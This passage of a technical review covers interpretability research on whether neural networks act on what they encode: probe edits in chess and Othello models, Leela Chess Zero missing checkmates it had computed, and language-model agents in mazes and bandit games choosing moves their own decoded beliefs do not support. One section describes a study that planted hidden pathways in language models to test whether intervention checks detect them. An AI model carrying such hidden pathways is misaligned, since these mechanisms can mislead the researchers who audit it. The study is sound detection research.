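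### Whether the findings conflict

Successful edits to the middle layers appear to show that chess models use the encoded board. The attack study appears to show that they don't, but its probes and gradients came from the last layer. Karvonen also edited the 8-layer model one layer at a time. Without any edit, 41.0 per cent of that model's moves are legal on the altered board.

| Layer edited | Moves legal on the edited board |
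|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 7.7% |
| Layer 2 | 23.0% |
| Layer 3 | 47.6% |
| Layer 4 | 73.4% |
| Layer 5 | 85.5% |
| Layer 6 | 77.2% |
| Layer 7 | 56.8% |
| Layer 8 | 42.5% |

Editing only the fifth layer worked nearly as well as editing several layers, but editing only the eighth had almost no effect. The board can probably still be read from the eighth layer, but no layers remain after it to turn a changed board into different moves.

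Both sets of results may therefore be right about different stages of the same computation. The model would work out the board by the middle layers, use it to choose moves in the next few layers, and carry it to the last layer without using it further. A probe at the last layer could then read the board accurately while sharing almost nothing with the output. Neither study tested this, and their models differ in size, notation and training data. Making Karvonen's edits in the middle layers of the 24 attacked models would test it directly.

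The illegal moves also fit this interpretation. Under attack, one of the most common errors was trying to move a piece that had no legal move, for example because it was blocked or because the king was in check and no move by that piece would end the check. A model that encoded every piece correctly could still make this mistake if it applied the rules badly, so the mistake doesn't show that the encoded board plays no part in choosing moves.

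However, the interpretation doesn't justify every claim about probes. A researcher who decodes the board perfectly from the last layer still can't conclude that the model's next move will be legal.

### What can matter and what normally does

If editing the encoded board changes the model's moves, then the encoded board can affect them. This doesn't establish that the model normally uses the encoded board, because the unedited network may compute the same moves in another way.

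Nanda and colleagues found signs of such a route in OthelloGPT. They looked for the first layer at which a probe reads the whole board correctly, and the first layer whose activations give the correct legal moves when passed straight to the output layer. From around the thirtieth move, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game, the empty squares are more likely to all be legal moves, so the network may be able to predict moves by simpler rules that don't need the whole board. Yet board edits in these late positions still worked, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The researchers suggest that the network may have several separate mechanisms, or that it may make a rough prediction in early layers and refine it later using the board. If it refines a prediction this way, the board would matter in ordinary play, but if the mechanisms are separate,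 the board might matter only when someone edits it.

To study how the model normally uses the encoded board, researchers can leave the encoding unchanged and disable the part of the network that seems to read it. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons (single units inside a layer) that follow simple rules about the board. For example, a rule might be that a square is empty, the next square on the diagonal is "yours" and the one after that is "mine". In one layer, rules of this kind described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well.

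The researchers then switched off the neurons for one pattern in positions where that pattern made a move legal. For squares outside the centre of the board, the move lost more than 90 per cent of its probability in 34 per cent of cases. When they switched off the same neurons in positions where a different pattern made the move legal, this happened in only 8 per cent of cases. So these neurons help turn the board into moves in ordinary play. But in most cases the move kept at least 10 per cent of its probability, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

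Editing a network's encoded board could show that the network can respond to the mate available after 1.f3 e5 2.g4, even if the unedited network plays Qh4 from memory.

### Choosing the layers and the size of the edit

An edit can come too early, before the network has computed the board. Karvonen's first-layer edit left only 7.7 per cent of moves legal, far fewer than with no edit. An edit can also come too late, when too few layers remain for the network to act on the new board. A failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses the encoded board, and a useful report gives the result for every layer.

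Editing several layers is more robust than editing one, because later layers can restore the old board if left unedited, but the effects of the edits add up. Karvonen found that the edit at each layer should be weaker when more layers are edited. Chawla and colleagues, who edited all eight layers at once, warn that this may be too strong an intervention.

Davis and colleagues set the length of their edit to half that of the normalised activations. Much smaller edits had little or no effect, and edits ten times as large made the network output nonsense. The researcher should choose the strength of the edit on one set of positions and test it on another. When Karvonen instead searched for a strength that worked in each position, the share of legal moves rose from 92 to about 98 per cent. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas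 and Wattenberg (2026) report almost no errors in OthelloGPT even after changing several squares at once, but they too tried a range of strengths for each test case. Their result shows what the best edit can achieve, and a single fixed strength might do worse.

### Control edits

Researchers compare an edit with a random one of the same size to check that its direction matters. In the chess network of Davis and colleagues, the top prediction stayed the same after 98.75 per cent of random edits but only 0.05 per cent of probe edits, so the size of the edit alone doesn't explain the change. A stricter control would remove a different piece, because that edit also follows a direction the network uses but should have different consequences.

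*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes another kind of control, in a language model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outcomes). The experiment took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied activations from the model's run on one board into its run on the other. With copying at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the best move for the board the activations came from in 66 cases, compared with 10 without copying. Activations from an unrelated board produced that same move in only 12 cases, so the effect depended on which board was the source. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing. Activations copied as late as layer 25 may carry over a move the model has already chosen, so the result shows where the decision is represented but not whether the model used an encoded board to reach it.

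### Edits that create unnatural states

An edit can also produce activations that no real game would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose normal activations have two coordinates and fill a circle of radius *r* around zero. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the circle because its distance from the centre is *r*√2.

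This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But the unusual activations may trigger a pathway that is inactive in normal runs, and that pathway could produce the answer the researcher expected. The edit would then seem to confirm that the network uses the fact, even though it never does so in normal runs.

A common safeguard is to check that edited activations look normal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, compares the direction and length of edited activations with the variation between ordinary runs. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curved region that normal activations occupy, instead of in a straight line that may leave it.

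But activations can look normal at the point of the edit and still have abnormal effects later. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they could tell which edits worked through one. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", they measured how far each successful edit had moved the activations from the nearest normal example. Using this distance to identify the edits that worked through a planted pathway gave an AUC of only 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing, because those edits tended to stay closer to normal activations than the others did.

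A better test examined what happened after the edit. It forced neurons in later layers to stay within the ranges seen in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the answer margin disappeared. The test identified the misleading edits with an AUC of 0.82 or more when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

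Without planted pathways, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits in GPT-2 and the Pythia models relied on neurons outside their normal range. In the more recent Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one kind of edit on a grammar task. For that edit, the researchers excluded the directions most likely to carry the real information, then searched for another direction that would produce the desired answer. A board edit is less prone to this problem because its direction comes from a probe trained to read the board, rather than from a search for any direction that changes the move.

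## A chess network that finds checkmate and plays another move

The neural network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is not a language model, but it is the clearest case of a network that fails to act on what it has computed. A chess program can establish that a position has only one winning move, and researchers can read the network's preferred move after every layer. Leela also plays well enough that a missed checkmate needs an explanation.

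The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats the 64 squares of the board as a language model treats tokens, with 768 activations for each square. Its two main outputs are the *policy*, which assigns a probability to every legal move, and the *value*, which estimates the chances that the player to move will win, draw or lose. In normal play, a search program uses both to explore possible continuations before the engine moves.

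Leela learned from games the engine played against itself, unlike Maia-2, which learned to imitate people. The policy learned to predict how often the search explored each move in a position relative to the others, and the value output learned to predict the result of the game. In most experiments on Leela, researchers switch the search off and take the policy's most probable move as the network's choice.

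### Looking ahead to the third move

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the network takes future moves into account. In one position, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. The paper counts each player's turn separately, so the rook move is the third move of the winning line.

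The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning first move. They kept those that Leela's network solved but a smaller version did not, which left about 22,500. They left out the puzzles Leela failed, since they wouldn't have known which future moves to look for.

In the first experiment, the researchers swapped activations one square at a time. For each puzzle, they made a second board with a small change, such as an extra pawn, so that Leela rated the correct move much lower but the smaller network was hardly affected. They then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the changed board's run into the original run. If this lowered the probability of the correct move, that square held information Leela needed.

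They measured the loss in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, swapping the destination square of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle among the squares with no special role averaged only 0.55.

The second experiment switched off single attention links. A transformer moves information between squares through components called attention heads, and each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 links of varying strength. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination (h4 to g6 in the example). Setting that one link to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 links to zero together had a much smaller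 effect.

Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict the third move from the network's activations, and it was right 92 per cent of the time. The probe predicts where a piece will go, not whether the line ends in checkmate.

Jenner distinguishes look-ahead from search in an online post with the same title as the paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The experiments show that Leela represents one future line, but not that it compares several. The puzzles are also unusual positions, and Jenner found the same mechanisms much less often in random ones.

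A commenter on the post objected that the network might only recognise patterns that span several moves. For example, it could learn that a knight move to g6 tends to win when the black king is in the corner and a rook can reach h4. Such a network would also need information about h4, so the swapping experiment would give the same result. Jenner replied that there is a continuum between narrow patterns and a general algorithm, and that Leela is probably somewhere in the middle, because the same attention heads matter in many positions. The experiments don't show where on that continuum Leela falls, but in either case the network uses information about future moves.

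### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues had left out. To test whether the network found the right move in a middle layer and later layers replaced it with another, they used the *logit lens*, which passes a middle layer's activations through the network's output layer. This shows the move the network would choose if the later layers added nothing.

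Sending a middle layer's activations straight to the output is simple in most language models, where each layer only adds to the residual stream. Leela's layers also rescale the running total after each addition, so the activations would reach the output in the wrong form. Sandmann and colleagues therefore kept the later layers' rescaling steps but set everything those layers add to zero. Also keeping some of the constants that the later layers add changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

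Some versions of the logit lens train an extra translation step to make each layer's readout match the final output. That would have been a poor choice here, because the training penalises differences between the two, and the researchers were looking for those differences.

The researchers then had the layers play a tournament against each other. They numbered the layers from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.

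| Move read from | Playing strength (Elo) |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Full network | 2268 |

The steady rise suggests that the readouts are meaningful. But the middle layers play at the level of beginners or weak club players, so when one of them picks the right move and the full network doesn't, this could be luck.

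### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if a middle layer solves it and the full network does not. The full network solved 88.6 per cent of a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. The paper's other figures imply that about 450 of the roughly 1,140 failures were forgotten puzzles.

To collect more of them, the researchers applied the filters that Jenner and colleagues had used to the 900,000 puzzles. The winning line had to be at least three moves long, and mates in one were excluded. The smaller network had to assign a probability below 5 per cent to the correct first move and above 70 per cent to the opponent's reply, so that the puzzle was hard but the line was forced. The correct first move had to be the top choice at some middle layer but not in the output. Finally, the full network had to assign more than 50 per cent to each of the player's later moves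 once the earlier moves had been played.

This produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The same filters without the last condition gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6 per cent end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. (The paper's abstract mentions "immediate checkmates", but the filters rule out mates in one.) The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In 68.3 per cent, the network plays a quiet move instead of the correct one.

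One position in the paper is a mate in two for Black. Black can take a piece on f1 with the queen, giving check, and then mate whatever White does. Every other first move leaves Black losing by the equivalent of more than four pawns. The table shows the probability of this capture (Qxf1+), of two other queen captures that give check but lose, and of a queen retreat to c8.

| Move read from | Qxf1+ (mates) | Qxh2+ | Qxg3+ | Qc8 |
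|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 31.0% | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| Full network | 5.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The correct move already has the highest probability after layer 0, but this probably reflects a general preference for queen captures, because so little computation has happened by then. The four available queen captures share 98 per cent of the probability there. At layer 12, the network separates the capture that mates from the two that lose. The attention link that Jenner and colleagues found is also in this layer, and cutting it in this position lowers the final probability of the correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. So information about the winning line affects the network's output, but the network still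 plays another move.

In a less dramatic case, also a mate in two, Black sacrifices the queen on b1, White recaptures, and a rook mates on a1. The full network gives the queen move 35.99 per cent and a quiet pawn move 36.12 per cent. This puzzle also counts as forgotten, although a tiny change in those figures would have made it count as solved.

At the end of layer 13, the correct move ranks first in 43.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. After the last attention step, where information moves between squares for the last time, it ranks first in 63.4 per cent, so this step seems to bring the solution back in some puzzles. Only a feed-forward step remains, which processes each square separately, and the solution in those 63.4 per cent is lost there.

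### What the value output shows

In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the value output rates the chance of winning as higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The researchers got these values by playing each move on the board and running the network again on the new position, so the comparison doesn't show whether the network had already identified the correct move in the original run.

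In the original position, the value output is mostly consistent with the policy's mistake. Averaged over the forgotten puzzles, it gives a 21.6 per cent chance of winning and a 36.3 per cent chance of losing, compared with an average 63.0 per cent chance of winning for solved puzzles. In the mate with the capture on f1, it gives Black a 1.4 per cent chance of winning before the capture and 99.8 per cent after it.

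The condition on later moves has the same limitation. It shows that the network can finish the winning line once the first move has been played, but not that it had found the rest of the line beforehand. Only evidence from the original run could show that.

### Luck, or a preference for checks and captures

The researchers read a move from each of 14 layers before the last, so the correct move has 14 chances to appear. In 98.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, that move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. A layer that favoured such forcing moves would often produce the correct one without calculating anything, as layer 0 probably did in the example.

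To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. They counted a puzzle as showing look-ahead if swapping the third move's destination square did more to weaken the network's preference for the correct move than 95 per cent of swaps on random squares. Of the 5,597 suitable puzzles, 85.9 per cent showed look-ahead, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles.

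These results show that the network looks ahead, but a middle layer could still have found the correct move without look-ahead. To test this, the researchers took the 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at layer 13 and cut two links that carry information back from the third move. These were the link in layer 12 and a link in layer 13, in a head that Cruz (2025) had identified in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. The correct move lost first place in 32.2 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 8.4 per cent when the researchers instead cut the strongest other link in each of the two heads.

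This is good evidence that look-ahead helped to produce some of the lost solutions. The 32.2 per cent is about 1,200 puzzles, or 14 per cent of the 8,648. Sandmann and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds, since the same information can reach the first move's square by other routes. But the test doesn't cover the other 4,867 puzzles, in which the correct move had already lost its top place by layer 13. In some of those, the correct move may never have come from look-ahead. The paper's statement that the network "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it" is therefore too strong for the whole set. It also conflicts with the finding that cutting the link lowers the correct move's final probability, which means the network does use the information to some extent.

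### Steering against safe play

The network usually replaces a forcing move with a quiet one, so Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned a general preference for safe play. They measured such preferences with terms from an older version of the chess program Stockfish, which scores features of a position such as the safety of each king. For a feature *c*, the preference at a given layer is

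Σ *p*(*m*) · [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(before)]

where *p*(*m*) is the probability that the layer gives to move *m*, and the sum runs over all legal moves. Suppose a layer gives 60 per cent to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 40 per cent to one that worsens it by 5. Its preference for king safety is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4.

On 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

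This shift could accompany the lost solutions without causing them, so the researchers steered the network against it. For each feature, they used ordinary game positions rather than puzzles to calculate which small change to the activations would most quickly raise the full network's preference for that feature. The most effective edit pushed the activations at layer 13 away from the direction for reducing the opponent's threats, by half the activations' average length. They chose this setting on the general puzzles and then applied it to the large set of forgotten ones, where it recovered 71.7 per cent.

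On the general puzzles, steering raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, much more than random directions did. The network solved 519 additional puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. However, the gains included 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so in those cases steering can't have restored a solution that an earlier layer had found. Part of its effect must come from making the network play more aggressively on puzzles that reward aggression.

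The researchers also considered whether steering simply makes checks and captures more likely. Steering tended to work better with features that distinguish these moves from quiet ones, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety features worked clearly better than this relationship predicted.

Another result supports the idea that late layers override a solution. Steering at layer 2 instead recovered 240 forgotten puzzles from the general set. The correct move's probability hardly changed through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds appeared in the final layer. The early edit therefore seems to have worked mainly by weakening the final layer's override.

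Together, these experiments make it plausible that a preference for safe play causes many forgotten puzzles. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments don't identify the mechanism. They also found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but tested causes in only one network.

### Whether the late shift helps on balance

The full network is about 600 Elo points stronger than layer 13. By the standard Elo formula, it would score roughly 97 per cent against it, so the last layer greatly improves play on the whole.

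Even on hard puzzles, the last layer helps more often than it hurts. At layer 13, the correct move ranks first in 76.7 per cent of the 23,601 solved puzzles, so the last layer corrects the choice in about 5,500 of them. It spoils the choice in 3,781 forgotten puzzles. The true difference is probably smaller, because the extra condition on later moves reduced the number of forgotten puzzles.

This doesn't show that the caution itself is useful, since the last layer does many other things. The steering results suggest that the network is too cautious for puzzles, but puzzles are positions where a surprising attacking move wins. In an ordinary position, an unsound sacrifice usually loses the game. Testing whether less caution makes Leela stronger would require playing full games with a steered network.

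### The training target and the search

The policy was trained to match the results of a search rather than to solve puzzles, so it might miss winning moves because the search missed them too. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. The search gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average, and the most visits in 99.4 per cent of puzzles. Layer 13 matched the search results better than the final output did in 77.5 per cent of puzzles.

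They therefore call forgotten puzzles a failure of the network, not of its training objective. These positions most likely never occurred in training, but if they had, the target would have been the correct move. This distinction holds for each position taken separately, but training also depends on which positions come up. The network learned from games in which caution was usually right, and it seems to have stayed cautious in positions where caution is wrong.

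In normal play, the search corrects most of these mistakes. At each position it reaches, it follows the move with the highest

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average value found so far after the move, *P* is the policy's probability for it, *n* is the number of visits to that move, and *N* is the number of visits to all moves in the position. The factor *c* grows slowly with the number of visits. A low *P* delays the first visit to a winning move. After that visit, the value output for the new position is usually favourable, so *Q* rises and the search visits the move more often.

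The researchers measured how many forgotten puzzles the engine solved with different amounts of search. They compared the normal engine with one that took its policy from layer 13.

| Positions searched | Normal policy | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With enough search the two are almost equal, so the last layer mostly increases the search needed to find these solutions. A network that acts on its first output doesn't have search to correct it.

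### A missed mate in one

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, the 2026 study of another Leela network, examines a position where White can checkmate in one move by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8 per cent, lower than the 35.8 per cent it gives a pawn capture on g7.

The researchers traced the features (directions in the activations with a recognisable meaning) that affect the mating queen move. The move is mate partly because a black rook on f7 does not defend h7. One feature marks the squares that the rook defends. When the researchers copied that feature's activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3 per cent. A fall is expected, because the move would not be mate if h7 were defended. The network therefore uses a fact on which the mate depends,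 but it still plays another move.

White's own pawn on g2 has no bearing on the mate, but removing it raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7 per cent. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn, with the pawn still on the board, had almost the same effect. The researchers conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence. They say the pawn makes the queen on h3 look protected and the king look safe, so the network is less likely to move the queen.

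The evidence for each step of that account is weaker than the evidence for the pawn's overall effect. When the researchers directly suppressed the feature linked to the queen's protection, the probability of the mating move rose by less than 4 percentage points, a small fraction of the increase from removing the pawn.

In another position in the same study, the network chooses a mating move, but its choice depends partly on whether the move also stops the opponent's threat of mate. That threat is irrelevant, because checkmate ends the game. These are only two case studies, but they suggest that the network evaluates a mating move by attack and defence, as it does other moves, without a separate rule that checkmate always wins.

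## Agents that have the right information and take the wrong action

Leela's missed checkmates are clearly mistakes, because each puzzle has only one winning move and the network's purpose is to win. Errors are harder to diagnose when a language model works as an agent, taking a series of actions to complete a task. Suppose an agent crossing a maze walks into a wall. It might encode the wrong position and so treat the wall as an open square. It might favour some outcome other than reaching the exit. Or it might encode the right position and favour the exit, but choose a move that fits neither. The move looks the same in all three cases, but only the third is a failure to act on available information.

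*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes errors in which a model appears to have the right information but take the wrong action. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, navigate small text mazes. When it needed a key to open a door on the route, it reached the goal in every run, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were the best available. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. Because the maze had become easier, the model probably hadn't lost track of its position. It may have favoured the key for its own sake, or wrongly treated it as part of the task.

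### The key-and-door maze

In October 2026, Okcu and colleagues, a team that shares members with the earlier one, used the same model to try to separate the three causes. Their maze is a 9 × 9 grid with 39 squares that the agent can enter. A locked door blocks the way to the goal, so the agent must fetch a key first. The maze has 142 possible states, defined by the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. At each step, the prompt includes the whole map and whether the agent holds the key, but no record of earlier moves. The model writes out its reasoning, then chooses left, right, up or down. The study covers 200 runs, with 3,194 decisions in total.

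The researchers use *belief* to mean a set of probabilities for the 142 states. They estimated it with three probes, one each for the position, the key and the door. They multiplied the probes' probabilities and dropped impossible combinations. They did this once with activations from the end of the prompt and once with those from the end of the reasoning. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the map, for example whether there was a wall to its left.

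They inferred the agent's preferences from its choices, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. It gives every state a value, calculated as a weighted sum of the model's average activations in that state, and assumes that the agent tends to move to states with higher values:

P(*a*) = exp *V*(*s*, *a*) / Σ exp *V*(*s*, *b*)

Here *V*(*s*, *a*) is the value of the state that action *a* leads to from state *s*, and the sum runs over all four moves *b*. The researchers chose the weights that made the agent's actual moves most probable. They fitted one set of values to the moves the agent made after reasoning, and another to the moves it made when forced to answer immediately.

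### Splitting regret into two parts

Regret is the value an agent loses by not taking the best action. Since the agent may be unsure which state it is in, the researchers average the regret over its belief *q*(*s*):

Δ = Σ *q*(*s*) · [max *V*(*s*, *b*) − *V*(*s*, *a*)]

In this formula, *a* is the action taken and the maximum is over all actions *b*. This *expected regret* is the sum of two parts, *R* and *I*. The *belief-action gap*, *R*, compares the agent's action with the single action that is best on average under its belief:

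*R* = max [Σ *q*(*s*) · *V*(*s*, *b*)] − Σ *q*(*s*) · *V*(*s*, *a*)

The *value of perfect information*, *I*, is what the agent could still gain by learning the true state before choosing:

*I* = Σ *q*(*s*) · max *V*(*s*, *b*) − max [Σ *q*(*s*) · *V*(*s*, *b*)]

For example, suppose the agent assigns probability 0.8 to state A and 0.2 to state B. Going left is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, and going right is worth 0 in A and 1 in B. On average, left is worth 0.8 and right is worth 0.2. If the agent goes right, *R* = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An agent that knew the state would always get 1, so *I* = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the total regret is 0.8. If the agent had gone left, *R* would be 0 but *I* would still be 0.2, because that part of the loss comes from the agent's uncertainty.

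### Better choices or vaguer beliefs

The table gives averages for all decisions and for the 762 decisions in states that the probes had not seen in training.

| Quantity | All, before reasoning | All, after | Unseen states, before | Unseen states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap *R* | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information *I* | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
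| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fit the decoded beliefs better, but those beliefs were less precise. In unseen states, the probes identified the exact square 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent after. Their top prediction was within one step of the correct square 95.5 per cent of the time before and 60.8 per cent after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

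However, less certain beliefs can reduce *R* without any change in the agent's action. If the belief in the example changes to 0.5 for each state, left and right are both worth 0.5 on average. The agent still goes right, but *R* falls from 0.6 to 0 and *I* rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The results for unseen states look similar, since *R* fell by 0.117, *I* rose by 0.088 and total regret hardly changed.

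The model may also have more precise information than the later probes could read. Arghal and colleagues found that reasoning shifts activations away from spatial cues and towards the next move. The later probes read only the last three tokens of reasoning, just before the model outputs its move. Earlier tokens may still encode the position, and the model can use them when choosing a move.

To rule out mistakes about the state, Okcu and colleagues separately analysed the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right both before and after reasoning. For these, *R* after reasoning was still 0.288. But the probes rarely got the exact position right in unseen states, so at most about 100 of these decisions can come from them. In the rest, the probes may have memorised which activations go with which state. The study also used only one maze layout, so it didn't test whether the probes or the inferred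 values would work in another.

### Values inferred from the choices they explain

The belief-action gap also depends on the inferred values, which predict the agent's behaviour poorly. In states not used to fit them, they predicted 29.2 per cent of its moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for choosing among the four moves at random. Even after reasoning, the inferred values usually predict a different move from the one the agent made. Some of that disagreement is counted in *R*, whether or not the agent made a mistake. An agent that always took the best route would have a positive *R* if the researchers had misjudged its preferences. *R* may have dropped after reasoning partly because the values fit the agent's behaviour better.

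Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent's behaviour alone doesn't uniquely determine its preferences and way of planning, even if we favour simple explanations. An agent that walks into a wall may want to reach the goal and choose badly, or want to stay where it is and choose well. To tell which is true, we have to assume something about its preferences that we can't learn by observing it.

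As a control, Okcu and colleagues fitted the values to the best moves instead of the agent's own. In a separate test with a four-room maze, this raised prediction accuracy from 45.4 to 96.0 per cent. The activations therefore contain enough information to rank the moves well. But the ranking came from a planning program's labels, and the model may never compute it. A probe for checkmate can similarly combine facts that the network represents separately.

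*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* uses the payoffs of the games its models play, so it does not need to infer values. It finds that acting optimally on the beliefs decoded by probes would have raised payoffs in about 95 per cent of games. This is more direct evidence that the models had useful information they did not act on, although it still depends on what the probes can decode.

### Settling on a move halfway through

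To find out when the model settles on a move, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and forced it to choose. In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning. The average probability of the move it finally made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the 753 decisions where the model stated a final choice in its reasoning, the forced choice had almost always stopped changing before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

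The model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling, and these changes rarely coincided with the correction of a factual error. For 46 decisions, the researchers also asked the model six questions at each point, covering whether there was a wall on each of the four sides, whether the agent had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times in these decisions, but an answer became right or wrong at the same moment in only 14 cases. The model switched from a best move to a worse one in 161 of the changes, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those. The questions covered only the agent's immediate surroundings, so the model could still have been wrong about the route to the goal.

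The clearest failures are three decisions in which the model tried to walk into a wall. When the researchers asked about the same map, it correctly reported each time that the direction was blocked. Since the reports came from separate runs, they don't prove that the model encoded the wall while it was choosing. The three cases also don't show how common such errors are, because the researchers picked them from a small set of failures.

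### Changing the reasoning or the activations

Changing the written reasoning had a large effect on the model's choice. The researchers combined the map from one decision with the first part of the reasoning from another, where the model had made a different move. Over 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the transplanted reasoning, depending on how much of the reasoning they used, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made with that map.

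Adding one sentence could change the model's choice. When the researchers added a statement that its second-choice move was correct, that move always became its first choice if the move it would eventually have made had a probability below 0.7. If that probability was at least 0.95, the switch happened 62.5 per cent of the time. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6 per cent of cases.

Editing activations had much less effect. The researchers pushed the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens along a direction associated with a particular move. This produced the intended move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a random push of equal size. Replacing all the activations for those tokens with activations from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases, even at the best layer.

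This comparison favours the text changes, because the transplants replaced the reasoning from its beginning, while the edits left everything before the last 12 tokens in place, including any earlier mention of the chosen move. The targeted edits also aimed at the move itself, not at the agent's encoded position, so the experiment, unlike the board edits for Othello and chess, doesn't test whether the model uses the position it encodes.

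### Correct calculations, wrong buttons

Other studies treat what a model writes in its reasoning as what it knows. In the button game of Schmied and colleagues, the prompt told the model which rule to follow, so the researchers didn't have to infer its preferences. The rule, called UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each button a score. In the version the model wrote out, the score is

average reward + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

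where *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of times the agent has pressed that button. The second term favours buttons that the agent has rarely tried. It is infinite for an untried button, so the agent should try every button before returning to a favourite.

Gemma2 27B played 64 games of 50 presses each. The researchers counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest score to the correct button. The paper reports that 87 per cent of calculations were correct in its main text and 89 per cent in its appendix, while its detailed results add up to about 90 per cent. In 58.1 per cent of all decisions, or about 64 per cent of those with correct calculations, the model calculated correctly but then made the *greedy* choice, pressing the best button it had already tried when an untried one scored higher. It calculated correctly and pressed the correct button in only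 21.6 per cent of all decisions, or about 24 per cent of those with correct calculations.

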